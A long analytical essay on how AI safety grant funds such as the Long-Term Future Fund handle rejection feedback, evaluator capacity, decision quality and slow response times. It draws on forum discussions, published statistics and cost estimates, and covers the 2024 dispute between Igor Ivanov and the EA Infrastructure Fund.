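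Another commenter then gave van der Holst the blunt feedback that the funders had not, saying that his pitch was "really bad" and showed no relevant experience, and that funders probably shouldn't back below-average companies. Van der Holst thanked him for being ruthless, explained that the pitch was a quick forum post, offered to send the full slides and asked for a call. The exchange supports the case for giving feedback, since the applicant wanted the criticism and wasn't offended. It also supports the case against, since one frank comment led to a request for a meeting, which funders say they don't have time for.

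Feedback can also help the next funder. One applicant said that funders had asked where else they had applied and what had happened, and that it was useful to pass on the reasons for a rejection and say which ones seemed fair. A fund can easily ignore this benefit because it goes to someone else. Funders could compare notes privately instead, but the same applicant was uncomfortable with grantmakers telling each other things that they wouldn't tell applicants. Zhang suggested a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read.

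The case for giving reasons is strongest when a fund thinks a project would be harmful. If the fund rejects the project without saying why, the founder may reasonably assume it was a poor match for that fund and take it elsewhere, where a funder with fewer doubts may pay for it. A confidential veto does little to reduce the danger unless the applicant or the other funders know about it.

Zhang's weakest premise is that applicants over-react to funders. The EA Funds adviser had seen feedback send projects in unhelpful directions, but when a reader pressed her, she conceded that neither she nor Zhang had evidence of how often this happens. The reader also asked what people were expected to do without feedback, other than change their plans at random or drop them. The former TripleByte interviewer said that rejected people make up their own theory of why they failed, so feedback only has to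 be better than that theory. Most of the theories he had heard from applicants in effective altruism were very cynical.

### "When in doubt, apply"

Funds were asking for more applications while giving fewer reasons for rejections. In October 2021, a guest manager at the EAIF made "Apply!" the main point of *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*. The manager wrote that an application could open a dialogue, and that the fund was unlikely to reject a promising idea just because some parts were unclear. Six months later, the manager added a correction in the comments, saying that the fund might reject an unclear application quickly and might not send feedback. Applicants could still think of applying as the start of a dialogue, but it might be one in which "you have to infer things yourself".

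EA Funds similarly told people on its application page to "please simply apply" if they were unsure of their eligibility. This is sensible advice for each individual applicant, because a one-in-five chance of a grant is worth spending two hours on a form.

Telling people to just apply for a grant makes less sense when applicants learn nothing from failing. Without knowing how close they were, they can't tell whether to polish the proposal, change it completely or give up. A commenter under *Grantmakers should give more feedback* thought that people without experience of the system greatly overestimated the chances of getting a grant. This made rejection more painful and made it harder for applicants to raise money elsewhere, because everyone asked why they didn't just apply for a grant. She wanted funders to drop the slogan but not to write more feedback, since the shortage of trusted evaluators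 was already a large part of the problem.

Someone else in that discussion doubted that people apply too often. Suppose an applicant spends ten hours on a proposal with a 20% chance of success. If a grant would leave her $10,000 better off than her next-best option, applying is worth $2,000 to her on average, or $200 an hour. Applying would waste her time only if the grant were barely better than her alternative. This calculation leaves out the hurt of rejection, and applicants who have been rejected three times, who would benefit most from being told why, probably have less than a 20% chance on their fourth attempt.

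### What 615 explanations would cost

*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* counts 878 applications to the LTFF and 263 grants in the year to March 2023. Giving every rejected applicant a reason would therefore have meant writing up to 615 explanations. The true number was smaller, because some applicants withdrew and the fund referred others elsewhere.

If a manager spent 30 minutes on feedback for each rejected applicant, including rereading the notes, writing a few careful paragraphs and checking them with a colleague, the work would take about 308 hours a year, or six hours a week. That is about as much time as one manager gave the fund, and about 11% of the whole fund's estimated capacity of 1.5 full-time equivalents. In the same time, the fund could have evaluated some 95 applications, roughly as many as arrived in a month in early 2023.

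This is a lot of time for a fund that was already falling behind, and I think Zhang was right to reject detailed feedback for everyone. But it is well below what some people feared. In 2022, a defender of the FTX Future Fund guessed that proper feedback might reduce an applicant's chance of funding by 30% or 50%, and said he would rather have a 20% chance without feedback than a 10% chance with it. To use up 30% of the LTFF's capacity, managers would have had to spend almost an hour and a half on every rejection. The commenter later agreed that choosing the main reason from a list was probably fine.

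Shorter or more selective feedback changes the result a great deal:

| Feedback given | Applicants | Time for each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few careful paragraphs to everyone | 615 | 30 minutes | 308 |
| A few careful paragraphs to the best fifth of rejections | 123 | 30 minutes | 62 |
| One or two sentences to everyone | 615 | 5 minutes | 51 |
| Ticked boxes that produce ready-made text | 615 | 30 seconds | 5 |

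The last time estimate comes from the former TripleByte interviewer, and the others are assumptions. None of them includes dealing with replies from applicants who want to argue, writing the ready-made text, or having a lawyer look at it.

Feedback could also save some time by preventing hopeless reapplications. The LTFF had a little over three hours for each application, so a 30-minute explanation would save as much time as it took if it prevented one such reapplication in about every six cases. That is a lot to expect, especially as evaluators reject hopeless applications quickly, so preventing one saves less time. A five-minute note would need to prevent a reapplication in only one in about 40 cases, and a 30-second note in fewer than one in 300.

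### Cheaper kinds of feedback

Also under *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, an applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recalled a rejection saying roughly that the application was not in the top so many per cent of those rejected, so SFF would not be giving detailed feedback. The message took SFF no extra work because its method already ranks applications. The applicant found it informative, gave up on the project in that form, and still thought that was the right decision.

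The LTFF could have done something similar with its own scores. Our machine learning graduate, who narrowly missed in August 2023, would have learned a lot from the words "just below the bar", and someone with a negative average would have learned as much from "far below". The fund could have shared these bands without commenting on anybody's character or disclosing what a referee said. It also wouldn't have had to settle on one reason when two evaluators had different ones. But the graduate still wouldn't have known what to improve, and many averages came from only one or two people.

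According to a commenter who knew the process at Innovate UK, a British government agency that funds business research, up to five anonymous assessors score each bid against set questions, and every bidder receives the scores and comments, successful or not. This would be difficult to copy at a fund with one main evaluator per application, because applicants could often guess who had given them a low score.

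How easily an evaluator can give reasons also depends on the type of selection. *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback*, by someone who has selected participants for AI Safety Camp, a research programme, distinguishes between selection with a fixed bar and selection for a limited number of places. With a fixed bar, the evaluator has to know why each person fell short, so passing on the reason takes little extra work. With limited places, most people are rejected because others stood out more, and the evaluator may never have read their applications closely. The author recommends individual reasons with a fixed bar and general feedback otherwise, including how competitive the process was and what it took to get in. The LTFF was somewhere in between, because it had a bar that moved with the money available.

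Published statistics are the cheapest help of all. In the discussion of the 2024 post, a fund manager took a few numbers from the database:

| Fund, 2023 | Applications | Grants | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | about 911 | 196 | 22% |
| EAIF | about 492 | 121 | 25% |

The manager warned that the totals included withdrawn and clearly irrelevant applications, so a serious applicant's chances were better than the acceptance rates. These rates are also a poor measure of how strict a fund is. The FTX Future Fund accepted around 4% of applications in 2022, though the manager thought its bar was, if anything, much lower than the LTFF's in 2023. Even so, someone thinking of applying to the LTFF replied that the figures were very useful and that they had guessed a success rate ten times lower. Others had apparently guessed far too high, so publishing the rate every year might have encouraged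 some people and spared others disappointment.

Lightspeed Grants, a fast funding programme that ran in the summer of 2023, told those it rejected by email that about 600 applicants had requested some $150 million in total and that it had planned to distribute $5 million. Applicants could see from these figures that rejection was only weak evidence that their project was poor.

*David Kristoffersson's quick takes* proposes that evaluators at AI safety funds score every application on the same set of strengths and weaknesses, and that the funds publish how often each one mattered. Applicants might also be able to request some of their own scores by automated email. Kristoffersson accepts that people would tailor their applications to the criteria, but argues that if the criteria are good, this should improve the projects as well as the applications.

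Zhang preferred what he called one-to-many feedback, in which people learn from what funders publish about others. For example, the LTFF's 2023 article on marginal grants described the sort of project that fell just above or below the bar, and readers liked its short summaries of why a fund might say no. Tom Barnes, another grantmaker, published a list of common mistakes, such as giving no references. He also told applicants not to read too much into a single rejection, because the process is extremely noisy. Nobody has to take a public example as a judgement on them, but applicants are not good at recognising their own projects in the descriptions. The LTFF had also stopped requiring detailed reports on its real grants. Those reports had been the best material of this kind.

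### SoGive's feedback to everyone

One small funder, SoGive, gave every applicant a reason. SoGive is a charity research organisation that advises donors, and *SoGive Grants: a promising pilot* describes the grants programme it piloted in 2022. The programme received 26 applications and funded six. It excluded AI safety research, which SoGive thought already had plenty of money, but it copied the EA Funds application form and attracted similar applicants, including researchers on other catastrophic risks.

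SoGive noticed that hardly any funder gave useful feedback and decided early on to provide it. Its staff spoke to 18 applicants by video, seven of them twice, so they had a lot to say. Quite a few applicants thanked them, but the work was emotionally tiring because it is hard to be honest without giving offence in a community where, in the report's words, "nobody wants to make enemies". Isobel, who ran much of the process, made it a rule not to answer replies to her feedback, which she found took the pressure off.

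The pilot also gives some evidence against Zhang's view that advice rarely rescues a proposal. One researcher had applied to start a new organisation that would look for neglected existential risks. SoGive thought the work would go better inside an existing institute, he agreed, and SoGive funded him there. Another applicant wanted to poll the public about nuclear winter, and SoGive helped him reduce his costs. But both applicants got their advice before the decision, from staff who had spent hours on their projects. This is close to the careful help that Zhang said was needed to rescue a proposal, and he thought the LTFF lacked the resources to give it.

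It is hard to tell how well SoGive's approach would work at a larger fund. The LTFF had about 30 times as many rejections, and SoGive found that the second round of calls added little and planned to do less if it ran the programme again. But its rule against replying would work at any size. The rule requires no extra work and addresses the fear that one email will turn into five.

Evaluators can also give more feedback to applicants who have put in more time. *Benefits of being rejected from CEA's Online Team* describes how a hiring manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism does this. People rejected at the first stage are told the general category of reason, such as too little relevant experience. Those who complete a work trial get a paragraph or two, and finalists get about a page. A grant fund could similarly give the least feedback on desk rejections, more on ordinary rejections and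 the most on near misses. The EA Funds adviser also thought feedback was most useful for near misses, provided the evaluator could name a change that would probably lead to a grant.

### Feedback policies since 2024

In the 2024 discussion, a fund manager hoped to add simple feedback that year to a new online dashboard, which the fund had built with the funding platform Manifund to keep grantees informed. The feedback would be general and take little effort to produce. The manager called this a prediction and not a commitment, and ranked it below hiring, fundraising and faster evaluation. The manager thought automated feedback might be mildly useful but wouldn't make applicants feel that anyone cared, because people value somebody giving up time for them.

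SFF has become stricter about feedback than its old ranking notice suggests. In its answers to applicants' questions, last updated in March 2026, SFF (2026) offers feedback only to applicants it has recommended for funding and "does not provide feedback of any kind" to the rest. It encourages them to apply again because each yearly round has new evaluators, who may judge differently. That advice is reasonable if decisions depend heavily on who evaluates the application, but then applicants cannot tell whether they were unlucky or their project was weak. Someone familiar with SFF's rounds wrote in July 2026 that it asks evaluators for some positive or negative comments on the organisations they assess. Perhaps SFF passes on only the comments about successful applicants.

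Software for sharing the reasons for funding decisions has improved more than the willingness to share them with applicants. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a funding platform whose widest sharing setting lets evaluators show their reasoning to every funder and every other evaluator, but not to applicants.

Some of the pressure for better rejections now comes from outside the funds. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, compares rejection letters from research fellowships and offers two templates. It recommends that every organisation at least send a letter that points people towards other opportunities and ways to improve their skills. An organisation could adopt such a template in an afternoon, but it wouldn't tell applicants why they were rejected.

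When EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, it promised quarterly reports with figures on all its grants and explanations of why it had made some of them. It didn't promise to give rejected applicants a reason. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, which invites applications at any time, doesn't mention feedback either.

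## 2023 onwards: what part-time evaluation does to the quality of decisions

Response times are fairly easy to measure, but they don't establish whether a fund picked the right projects. It is much harder to determine whether the part-time managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) chose well, and nobody has tested this properly.

### What would count as evidence

A proper test of how part-time evaluation affects decisions would give the same applications to part-time and full-time evaluators, fund projects chosen by each group, and compare the results some years later. No AI safety fund seems to have published anything like this. The available evidence consists of opinions from people who did the work, an outside review, and scattered remarks about individual grants.

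Grant outcomes would be the most convincing evidence, but they are hard to interpret. The LTFF backed unlikely projects in the hope that a few would go very well, so even a high failure rate could be consistent with good judgement. *Review of past grants* criticises a $100,000 LTFF grant for a video game. One person noted in reply that the fund made the grant when money was unusually plentiful, and that nobody can analyse long-term projects as rigorously as the charity evaluator GiveWell analyses global health. A single odd-looking grant among several hundred is also weak evidence about the fund's overall judgement.

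A success also can't show which kind of evaluator is better if part-time and full-time evaluators both funded it. The "great" grants that Asya Bergal lists in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* include SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving, which has full-time grantmakers, also counts the programme among its successes. Its chief executive, quoted by Hazell (2026) in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project run by some students. It now trains around 100 people at a time, and both funders may deserve credit.

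The LTFF also did little to follow up its grants. One of its managers said that the fund was too short of time, and expected to look back at a grant mainly when the same person applied for another. That would miss the people who gave up and left the field, whose grants probably went worst. The fund let each manager decide whether to estimate a project's value in numbers, and few did, so there was often no forecast to compare with the result.

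Agreement between evaluators is much quicker to check. If two people separately give the same application very different scores, at least one of them is wrong. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, wrote in a comment under *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that quite a few grants looked marginal to some managers and "pretty negative" to others, particularly more experienced managers. By then most applications had only one main evaluator, so an applicant's result could depend a good deal on who that was. Agreement wouldn't prove that a decision was right, though, since evaluators who know the same people may make the same mistakes.

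The good projects that a fund turned down are the hardest to identify. For January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 37.4% counting desk rejections and 50.0% excluding them, which implies that about a quarter of applications were desk-rejected. With little work, the fund could have estimated how many good projects it was missing by rereading a random 50 of these desk rejections and looking up what the applicants did next.

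In an outside review, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), the donor adviser Giving What We Can found that the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for selecting them. It also found that the fund needed to record more and better reasoning and respond faster, and attributed these problems mainly to the difficulty of expanding its evaluation capacity. It saw no clear reason for donors to favor either the LTFF or the Longtermism Fund, run by Longview Philanthropy's staff, over the other.

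Giving What We Can's evaluation is the nearest thing to a comparison between a part-time fund and a professionally staffed one, but it is weak evidence. It spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning and correspondence, so its failure to find a difference doesn't mean there was none.

### Familiar people and modest requests

Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, made the most specific case that lack of time was harming decisions. In an August 2023 comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she wrote that managers had a fair amount of power but very little time, training or guidance, so they relied heavily on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. She added that the fund could easily support people from effective altruism and the related rationalist community, but was much less likely to notice a promising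 outsider.

Kagan thought the shortage of time also made the fund less ambitious. A new organisation with a large budget, or an unfamiliar account of how a project would do good, takes a long time to assess. Managers therefore tended to fund individuals and were more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's view of a person or organisation.

Relying on another funder's view is a reasonable way to save time, but it removes some of the benefit of having two funders. Suppose each funder has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular good project. If they judge independently, the chance that both reject it is 16%. If the second copies the first, that chance is 40%, and applying to both doesn't improve the applicant's odds.

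Kagan was the manager who had left because of her work on the board of Effective Ventures. In April 2023, Robinson, Ross and Beckstead (2023) announced in *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* that she had resigned from the board over disagreements with its strategy. She didn't go back to the LTFF, because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. The dispute may have influenced her view of the fund, but she agreed with much of Bergal's post and was enthusiastic about the planned changes.

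Some of what Kagan described has other explanations. The LTFF had come to specialise in individuals and small, early-stage projects, which few other funders supported at first, so its many small grants aren't in themselves a sign of caution. Applicants the managers knew may also have been stronger on average. To separate favouritism from quality, the fund would have to compare known and unknown applicants with similar records, and nobody has published that comparison.

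Bergal wrote that she had "no particular reason to think" the quality of grantmaking had declined. She added this after an early reader thought her draft made her seem negative about the fund overall. Her statement is compatible with Kagan's description of how the fund normally worked, because she was comparing the fund with its own past, and it could have favoured familiar people all along.

Bergal's remark isn't strong evidence that quality held up either, because most managers were working alone by then and a decline would have been hard to notice.

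Lack of time can also lead a fund to reject a project that nobody has examined properly. ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, funds work in many fields, including AI safety. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), it received 654 applications and funded 42. Alexander told the other 612 applicants that many of them had great ideas, some of which he couldn't fund because the programme couldn't evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable. He didn't say how many he rejected for this reason, and he also cited conflicts of interest and a shortage of money.

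A large pool of volunteer evaluators is not much help to an applicant whose subject none of them understands. Volunteer experts assessed the ACX Grants shortlist, and about 100 more people offered to help but went unused because no application clearly matched what they knew.

Employing full-time staff doesn't remove the problem. Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals get rejected or wait too long because there were too few people to evaluate them. He was trying to persuade readers to become grantmakers, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but the admission is also unflattering to his former employer.

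### What a missed project costs

Advice for new grantmakers from 2026 includes a calculation that helps show which mistakes matter. Suppose a grantmaker finds or creates a project worth ten times the funding bar per dollar, and gets it $1 million that would otherwise have gone to a project exactly at the bar. The gain is equivalent to $9 million of grants at the bar. Moving $1 million from a project at the bar to one at 1.5 times the bar gains only $500,000, as does stopping a $1 million grant to a project at half the bar. Finding the excellent project is 18 times as valuable as either of these improvements.

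The author meant this as a reason to look for great opportunities instead of agonising over borderline ones. Part-time evaluators have little time to do so, because applications easily fill their fund hours. At Coefficient Giving, Hazell and his colleagues could also write calls for proposals, look for founders and persuade existing grantees to take on new work. However, Kim (2026) points out in *What's wrong with grantmaking?* that grantmakers who look for projects also tend to search their own networks. More time for searching might just produce more grants to familiar people.

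The same arithmetic applies to projects already in the queue. The LTFF's average grant in the year to March 2023 was about $34,600. Rejecting a project of that size worth ten times the bar would have lost the fund the equivalent of $311,000, while funding one worth half the bar would have lost it $17,300. Eighteen such poor grants, about 7% of the year's total, would have lost as much as that one rejection.

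On these numbers, the habit Kagan described could do far more harm than careless scoring near the bar. A hurried evaluator would do better to spend an extra hour on a stranger with an unusual plan than on deciding whether a familiar applicant should score 2.8 or 3.0.

But the calculation assumes that such projects exist and that someone can recognise them, and it leaves out harmful projects. If the fund supported a project worth minus ten times the bar instead of an ordinary one, it would lose value equal to 11 times the project's budget, which is slightly worse than missing the excellent project.

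### People who do the work themselves

Parikh made the main argument for part-time evaluators in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, his explanation of the LTFF's closing in August 2026. He writes that full-time grantmakers have little contact with the practical work of building organisations or doing technical research. Few of them understand any area deeply without years of earlier experience in it, so they find it hard to back an idea that others overlook or consider low-status. He adds that they can be slow to change their minds, because they have made commitments to the community and have to seek out new information that a researcher or founder would come across at work.

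The LTFF therefore relied largely on people who mostly did the kind of work it wanted to fund and made grants on the side. Parikh was more concerned with the field's ability to notice and act on important considerations that others underrate than with a shortage of evaluator hours. He didn't think that shortage was the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well.

Three months earlier, Luke Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2026) had argued nearly the opposite in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Dozens of philanthropists hoped to give away tens of billions of dollars, and he thought far too few people could vet and create projects for them. Each man was defending the model he knew, since Muehlhauser worked at Coefficient Giving and was looking for grantmakers, while Parikh was leaving a fund built on part-timers.

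Hazell agrees with part of Parikh's case. He warns that full-time grantmakers know one or two areas well at best and have to defer to others on the rest, and that anyone who wants to spend six months on a single question should probably do something else. But he also thinks that some supposedly obvious grants may be obvious only to someone who has spent months immersed in that area. An LTFF manager who did AI research all week would have that background for a proposal close to their research, but might not know much more than a generalist about a policy campaign in Brussels.

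Parikh also concedes that dedicated staff are a great help at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds, particularly for getting through the kind of small grants the LTFF mostly made. His case for practitioners is more persuasive for unusual projects, where the right decision depends on seeing what others miss. But these projects also take the longest to assess. If Kagan was right, managers knew enough to take a risk on them but often lacked the time to apply that knowledge.

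People who work in a field also have friends and rivals in it. When Parikh announced that part of the LTFF's remaining money would go through Lightcone Commons, the funding platform run by his fellow manager Oliver Habryka, he said that Lightcone would waive its fees to avoid any perception of a conflict of interest. A reader replied that bias in choosing recipients was the more important conflict, since many of them would be friends and former colleagues of the grantmakers. ACX Grants had a more direct conflict in 2025, when two of its 42 grants went to projects led by its own evaluators. It brought in an outside funder to share those two grants.

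### Why more evaluators didn't simply help

Recruiting less experienced evaluators would have added evaluation time, but also given Bergal more to check as chair. In a reply under *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she described weaker evaluators who wanted to reject a grant she thought would be really good, or who missed a consideration that made a grant pretty bad.

Suppose a chair has five hours a week for checking decisions, and needs ten minutes to check a trusted colleague's work but 40 minutes to check a newcomer's. She can check 30 decisions a week from trusted colleagues, or seven or eight from newcomers. The LTFF was receiving about 21 applications a week in early 2023. With a team of newcomers, it would have fallen further behind every week, and hiring ten more wouldn't have helped because the chair would still have had time to check only seven or eight decisions.

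These times are made up, but the problem arises wherever one person has to approve everything. Training newcomers would reduce it if they stayed long enough. Coefficient Giving has hired generalist grantmakers straight from university, and some directed large sums within 18 months. But it can take on only as many as its experienced staff can manage.

An LTFF manager pointed out another drawback in 2025. It takes as long to assess the judgement of someone who will work ten hours a week as that of a full-time employee, but the fund gets only a quarter of the work. Part-timers also tend to leave sooner. This doesn't seem decisive on its own. If recruiting someone took 40 hours, a person giving five hours a week would work that many hours in about two months. Checking their work, unlike recruiting them, continues for as long as the chair doesn't trust them.

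Joel Becker, a regrantor at Manifund, proposed in a comment under Bergal's post that senior managers check only the riskier projects that junior evaluators want to fund. The junior evaluators would get extra training in how projects can do harm, and the fund would approve their low-risk choices without further review.

If the junior evaluators want to fund 30 of 100 applications and consider 20 of those 30 low-risk, the chair has to check only the other ten instead of all 100. Even at 40 minutes each, this takes less than seven hours.

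The 90 applications she doesn't see may include both of the mistakes Bergal described. The 70 rejections could include an excellent project, and the 20 approvals could include a harmful one, since an evaluator who misses a danger will also rate the project as low-risk. Becker had expected expertise to matter less for marginal grants, because they differ little in value, but Parikh replied that experienced managers saw serious downsides in some of them. Becker suggested that a fund more worried about missing great projects could reverse the rule and have senior staff check rejections.

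The proposal would be safer if the chair also read a random nine of the 90. If five of the 90 contained a serious mistake, she would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one, and about a 96% chance over six such batches. The checks would take her another six hours per batch, but she would learn whether the junior evaluators' errors were rare enough to tolerate.

Becker's idea looks worth trying for small, ordinary requests such as a laptop, a conference trip or a few months of study. The 2026 advice on finding great projects similarly recommends funding small opportunities that are in scope, seem great and are unlikely to do any harm beyond wasting the money. SoGive's good experience with junior staff also supports the idea a little, but that programme was tiny, and no fund seems to have published a trial of Becker's version.

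### Grantmakers from outside the field

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued that AI safety funders lacked expertise in traditional grantmaking. He had looked through the public profiles of grantmaking staff at the LTFF, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two other funders, and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He thought the staff had learned their methods from each other and relied on intuition where other foundations used written criteria.

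He had run funding competitions for homelessness services, in which independent judges scored applicants against a published list. A housing programme could get up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. LTFF evaluators, by comparison, only expressed their overall impression as a number from −5 to +5. He thought written criteria would help evaluators notice when they were favouring familiar kinds of work, especially academic research over political advocacy.

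All five funders had turned his group down, and it had closed for lack of money, so he was not a neutral observer. His survey also included full-time staff at Open Philanthropy and Longview, so if the lack of outside experience is a problem, part-time work did not cause it.

One LTFF manager told the critic that the fund deliberately chose people with different principles and so had no common criteria. Another had once liked the idea of estimating how much each project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but had concluded that such estimates were too hard and that funders mostly had to make qualitative guesses. A third grantmaker worried that applicants would chase the targets, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The critic answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and could override the total score if they explained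 why.

He wrote that AI governance grantmakers hadn't learned from experience because they get almost no feedback on which projects succeed. The same lack of feedback makes it hard to know whether the criteria would work, because nobody can tell which items belong on the list or how many points each deserves. Counting occupied apartments is much easier than measuring whether a research paper made an AI disaster less likely. Written criteria could still make evaluators more consistent, and a fund could test that in a few weeks by having two people score the same 50 applications with and without the criteria.

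He also suggested hiring experienced grantmakers full-time to examine budgets, staffing and performance targets, while part-time specialists advised on the technical work. This would avoid some of Bergal's trouble with junior evaluators, because a chair could look at the candidates' past grants before deciding how far to trust them. The experienced grantmakers would add little to the evaluation of one researcher's six-month stipend, where the decision depends mostly on the person and the research. They would be more useful for applications from new organisations with large budgets, which Kagan thought part-time managers had struggled to take on.

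## 2023 to 2024: missed deadlines and what waiting cost applicants

In August 2023, Asya Bergal apologised in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* for setting false expectations about the fund's speed. In September, EA Funds still promised on its application form that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) would answer within eight weeks, and typically in four. That month, Nuño Sempere asked in Linchuan Zhang's public question session how long people were waiting. Zhang answered that the median was about a month and the mean about two months, which he called "obviously very bad". The mean wait was therefore about as long as the promised maximum.

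A reader the managers addressed as Ryan called the malfunction severe. He wrote that the two-month average presumably included many easy decisions, so the hard ones took longer. The application form warned that the fund might miss an applicant's own deadline, but not that it might take longer than its stated eight weeks. Ryan had also heard that applicants whose eight weeks had passed might have to send several emails and wait weeks more to find out what was happening. He accepted that AI safety needed a funder independent of Open Philanthropy, but thought donors should look for one elsewhere if the LTFF couldn't get the basics right.

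Zhang called this "very fair". He had thought the eight-week promise was already gone from the website, and said he would try to remove it quickly. He also suggested that readers consider giving to Manifund, which he thought was faster and which, as he understood it, had started partly because the LTFF was slow. Elsewhere in the session he wrote that the fund did "a pretty shitty job" for grantees. He was asking the same readers for donations, which gave him a reason to soften these criticisms.

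Caleb Parikh didn't think the criticism was fair. He agreed that the LTFF was slower than he wanted and slower than its website indicated, but doubted that Open Philanthropy was generally any faster. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Longview, and he didn't see how Ryan could know that the LTFF was worse than average. He also pointed out that the fund had handled many applications, mostly with part-time evaluators and in the aftermath of FTX's collapse.

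After talking it over, the two managers found that they had been using different standards. Parikh was comparing the LTFF with other funders, while Zhang was thinking of how often he had felt, as a fund manager, that he didn't have things under control. Both agreed that the fund should give applicants more accurate expectations, but that doing so would not have raised its impact by more than 10%. Even if the gain were only 1%, there would be little reason to wait, because 1% of the $9.1 million that the fund granted in the year to March 2023 is $91,000 and correcting a web page takes an afternoon.

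Another manager's defence was that the fund's grant volume had grown about fivefold in one to two years, especially in the last eight months, and that it would otherwise have been "totally rocking it" on the basics. Ryan replied that a temporary surge could excuse a couple of months of disorder, but not eight months to two years, and that at some point a fund has to adapt its systems. He also doubted that demand would fall back, because interest in AI safety was growing.

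The fund's figures mostly support Ryan. Applications had grown fivefold since 2020, but only by about 30% since the end of 2022. (The manager may have been thinking of grants, which grew faster.) Applications also stayed high. The fund received about 75 a month between May 2023 and March 2024, twice as many as in late 2021.

Zhang thought there were problems of habit as well as staffing. He wrote that ignoring one deadline makes it easier for a manager, or a whole team, to ignore the next. He wanted to clear the backlog and then make specific people responsible for their colleagues' deadlines. This was one of the fund's top four priorities at the time, though not the first.

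### The grants on hold

Some applicants were waiting for money rather than for an evaluator. At the start of July 2023, the LTFF had just under $1 million in reserve and had been spending about $1 million a month, so its managers had put roughly the weakest 40% of its fundable grants on hold. They expected to make several of these grants once they had raised more money.

The fund's managers had not given all the applicants an explanation. One applicant who had emailed twice in four months got an answer only after complaining in public. A manager then apologised for missing the emails and said an explanation should have just arrived.

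The fund was too short of money to pay these people, but it could still have told them what was happening. In the year to March 2023 it made about 22 grants a month. At that rate, holding 40% of grants would affect about nine people a month, and a manager could have written to all of them in under an hour.

Delays with different causes need different remedies. Suppose a fund approves one application on day 30 but puts it on hold for 90 days until the fund has money for it, while another application sits unopened for 110 days and gets a decision ten days later. Both applicants wait 120 days. A large donation on day 60 would have ended the first wait immediately but wouldn't have shortened the second. Another evaluator could have shortened the second wait, but that application might then have been put on hold too.

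The shortage of money also took up evaluators' time. Zhang said he was putting fundraising and public communication ahead of replying to applicants. Managers also spent time trying to pass good applications to other funders, and Open Philanthropy didn't want to commit to evaluating the ones the LTFF couldn't afford.

More money alone would not have ended the shortage of evaluators, however. In the same session, Oliver Habryka recommended that donors give the fund a "somewhat modest but not huge amount", because it had too few staff to make good use of more. His recommendation is good evidence of the shortage, since managers who are raising money rarely ask for less of it.

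### Ivanov and the EA Infrastructure Fund

The angriest public complaint concerned the LTFF's sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF). In March 2024 Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with people in effective altruism, published *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*. He had asked for a small grant so that he could treat clients who couldn't afford to pay. His account, with the dates that the fund's managers added, runs as follows:

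| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2023 | Ivanov applies and gives 24 November as a hard deadline. An automatic reply says the fund expects to decide by then. He stops taking new clients in case he gets the grant. |
| 20 November | The main evaluator, Tom Barnes, reaches an initial decision. |
| 24 November | The deadline passes without an answer. |
| 30 November | Barnes makes his final recommendation, for something more complex than Ivanov had proposed. |
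| 5 December | Parikh apologises and assures Ivanov of an update "within the next few days". |
| 18 December | Parikh writes that he expects to give a decision that week. |
| 30 January 2024 | Parikh says the fund is interested in a grant on different terms, subject to legal review. Ivanov takes this as a yes. |
| 23 February | Parikh says he is still consulting lawyers and, by Ivanov's account, promises an update within two weeks. |
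| 8 March | Ivanov decides to publish, having sent 35 emails to three managers. |

Parikh apologised, said many of the errors were his own, and regretted not being more realistic about the timing. But he disputed parts of the story. He said the fund had *rejected* the original application at the end of January and then begun looking for a version it could legally support, because a charity that pays for mental health care has to show a public benefit. He said he had also emailed on 4 March to explain that the grant was legally difficult. He thought he had generally given Ivanov aims rather than promises, but admitted he hadn't made the difference clear enough.

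Ivanov then quoted two of the emails. A reader judged the 5 December email to be a commitment and the 18 December email only a prediction, which seems correct. Another replied that people who hear that something will probably happen within a week naturally assume it is very likely to happen within two or three weeks. If the fund didn't mean that, it should have said the decision could take a month or more.

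Frank Bellamy defended the fund. He argued that an automatic message saying a fund "expects" to decide by a certain date is not a promise, and that without exact quotations it was plausible that nobody had promised anything. If so, he said, Ivanov had been imprudent to rearrange his life around a pending application and had defamed the EAIF by accusing it of lying. Bellamy is right about the automatic message, but the email of 5 December contained an assurance that Parikh didn't keep. Breaking an assurance isn't the same as lying, though, and nothing in the quoted emails suggests that Parikh meant to deceive anyone.

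Readers also disagreed about Ivanov's own decisions. One warned that an expression of interest is not a commitment, and compared Ivanov to a professor who resigns before the new contract arrives. Another answered that a therapist can't ethically drop existing patients when a grant comes through, so Ivanov had to stop taking new ones in advance or delay the project. A third thought it was up to Ivanov to explain this to the fund. Parikh wrote that he hadn't known Ivanov had stopped taking clients completely. Ivanov said he had made clear in his application that he expected to start soon after the deadline.

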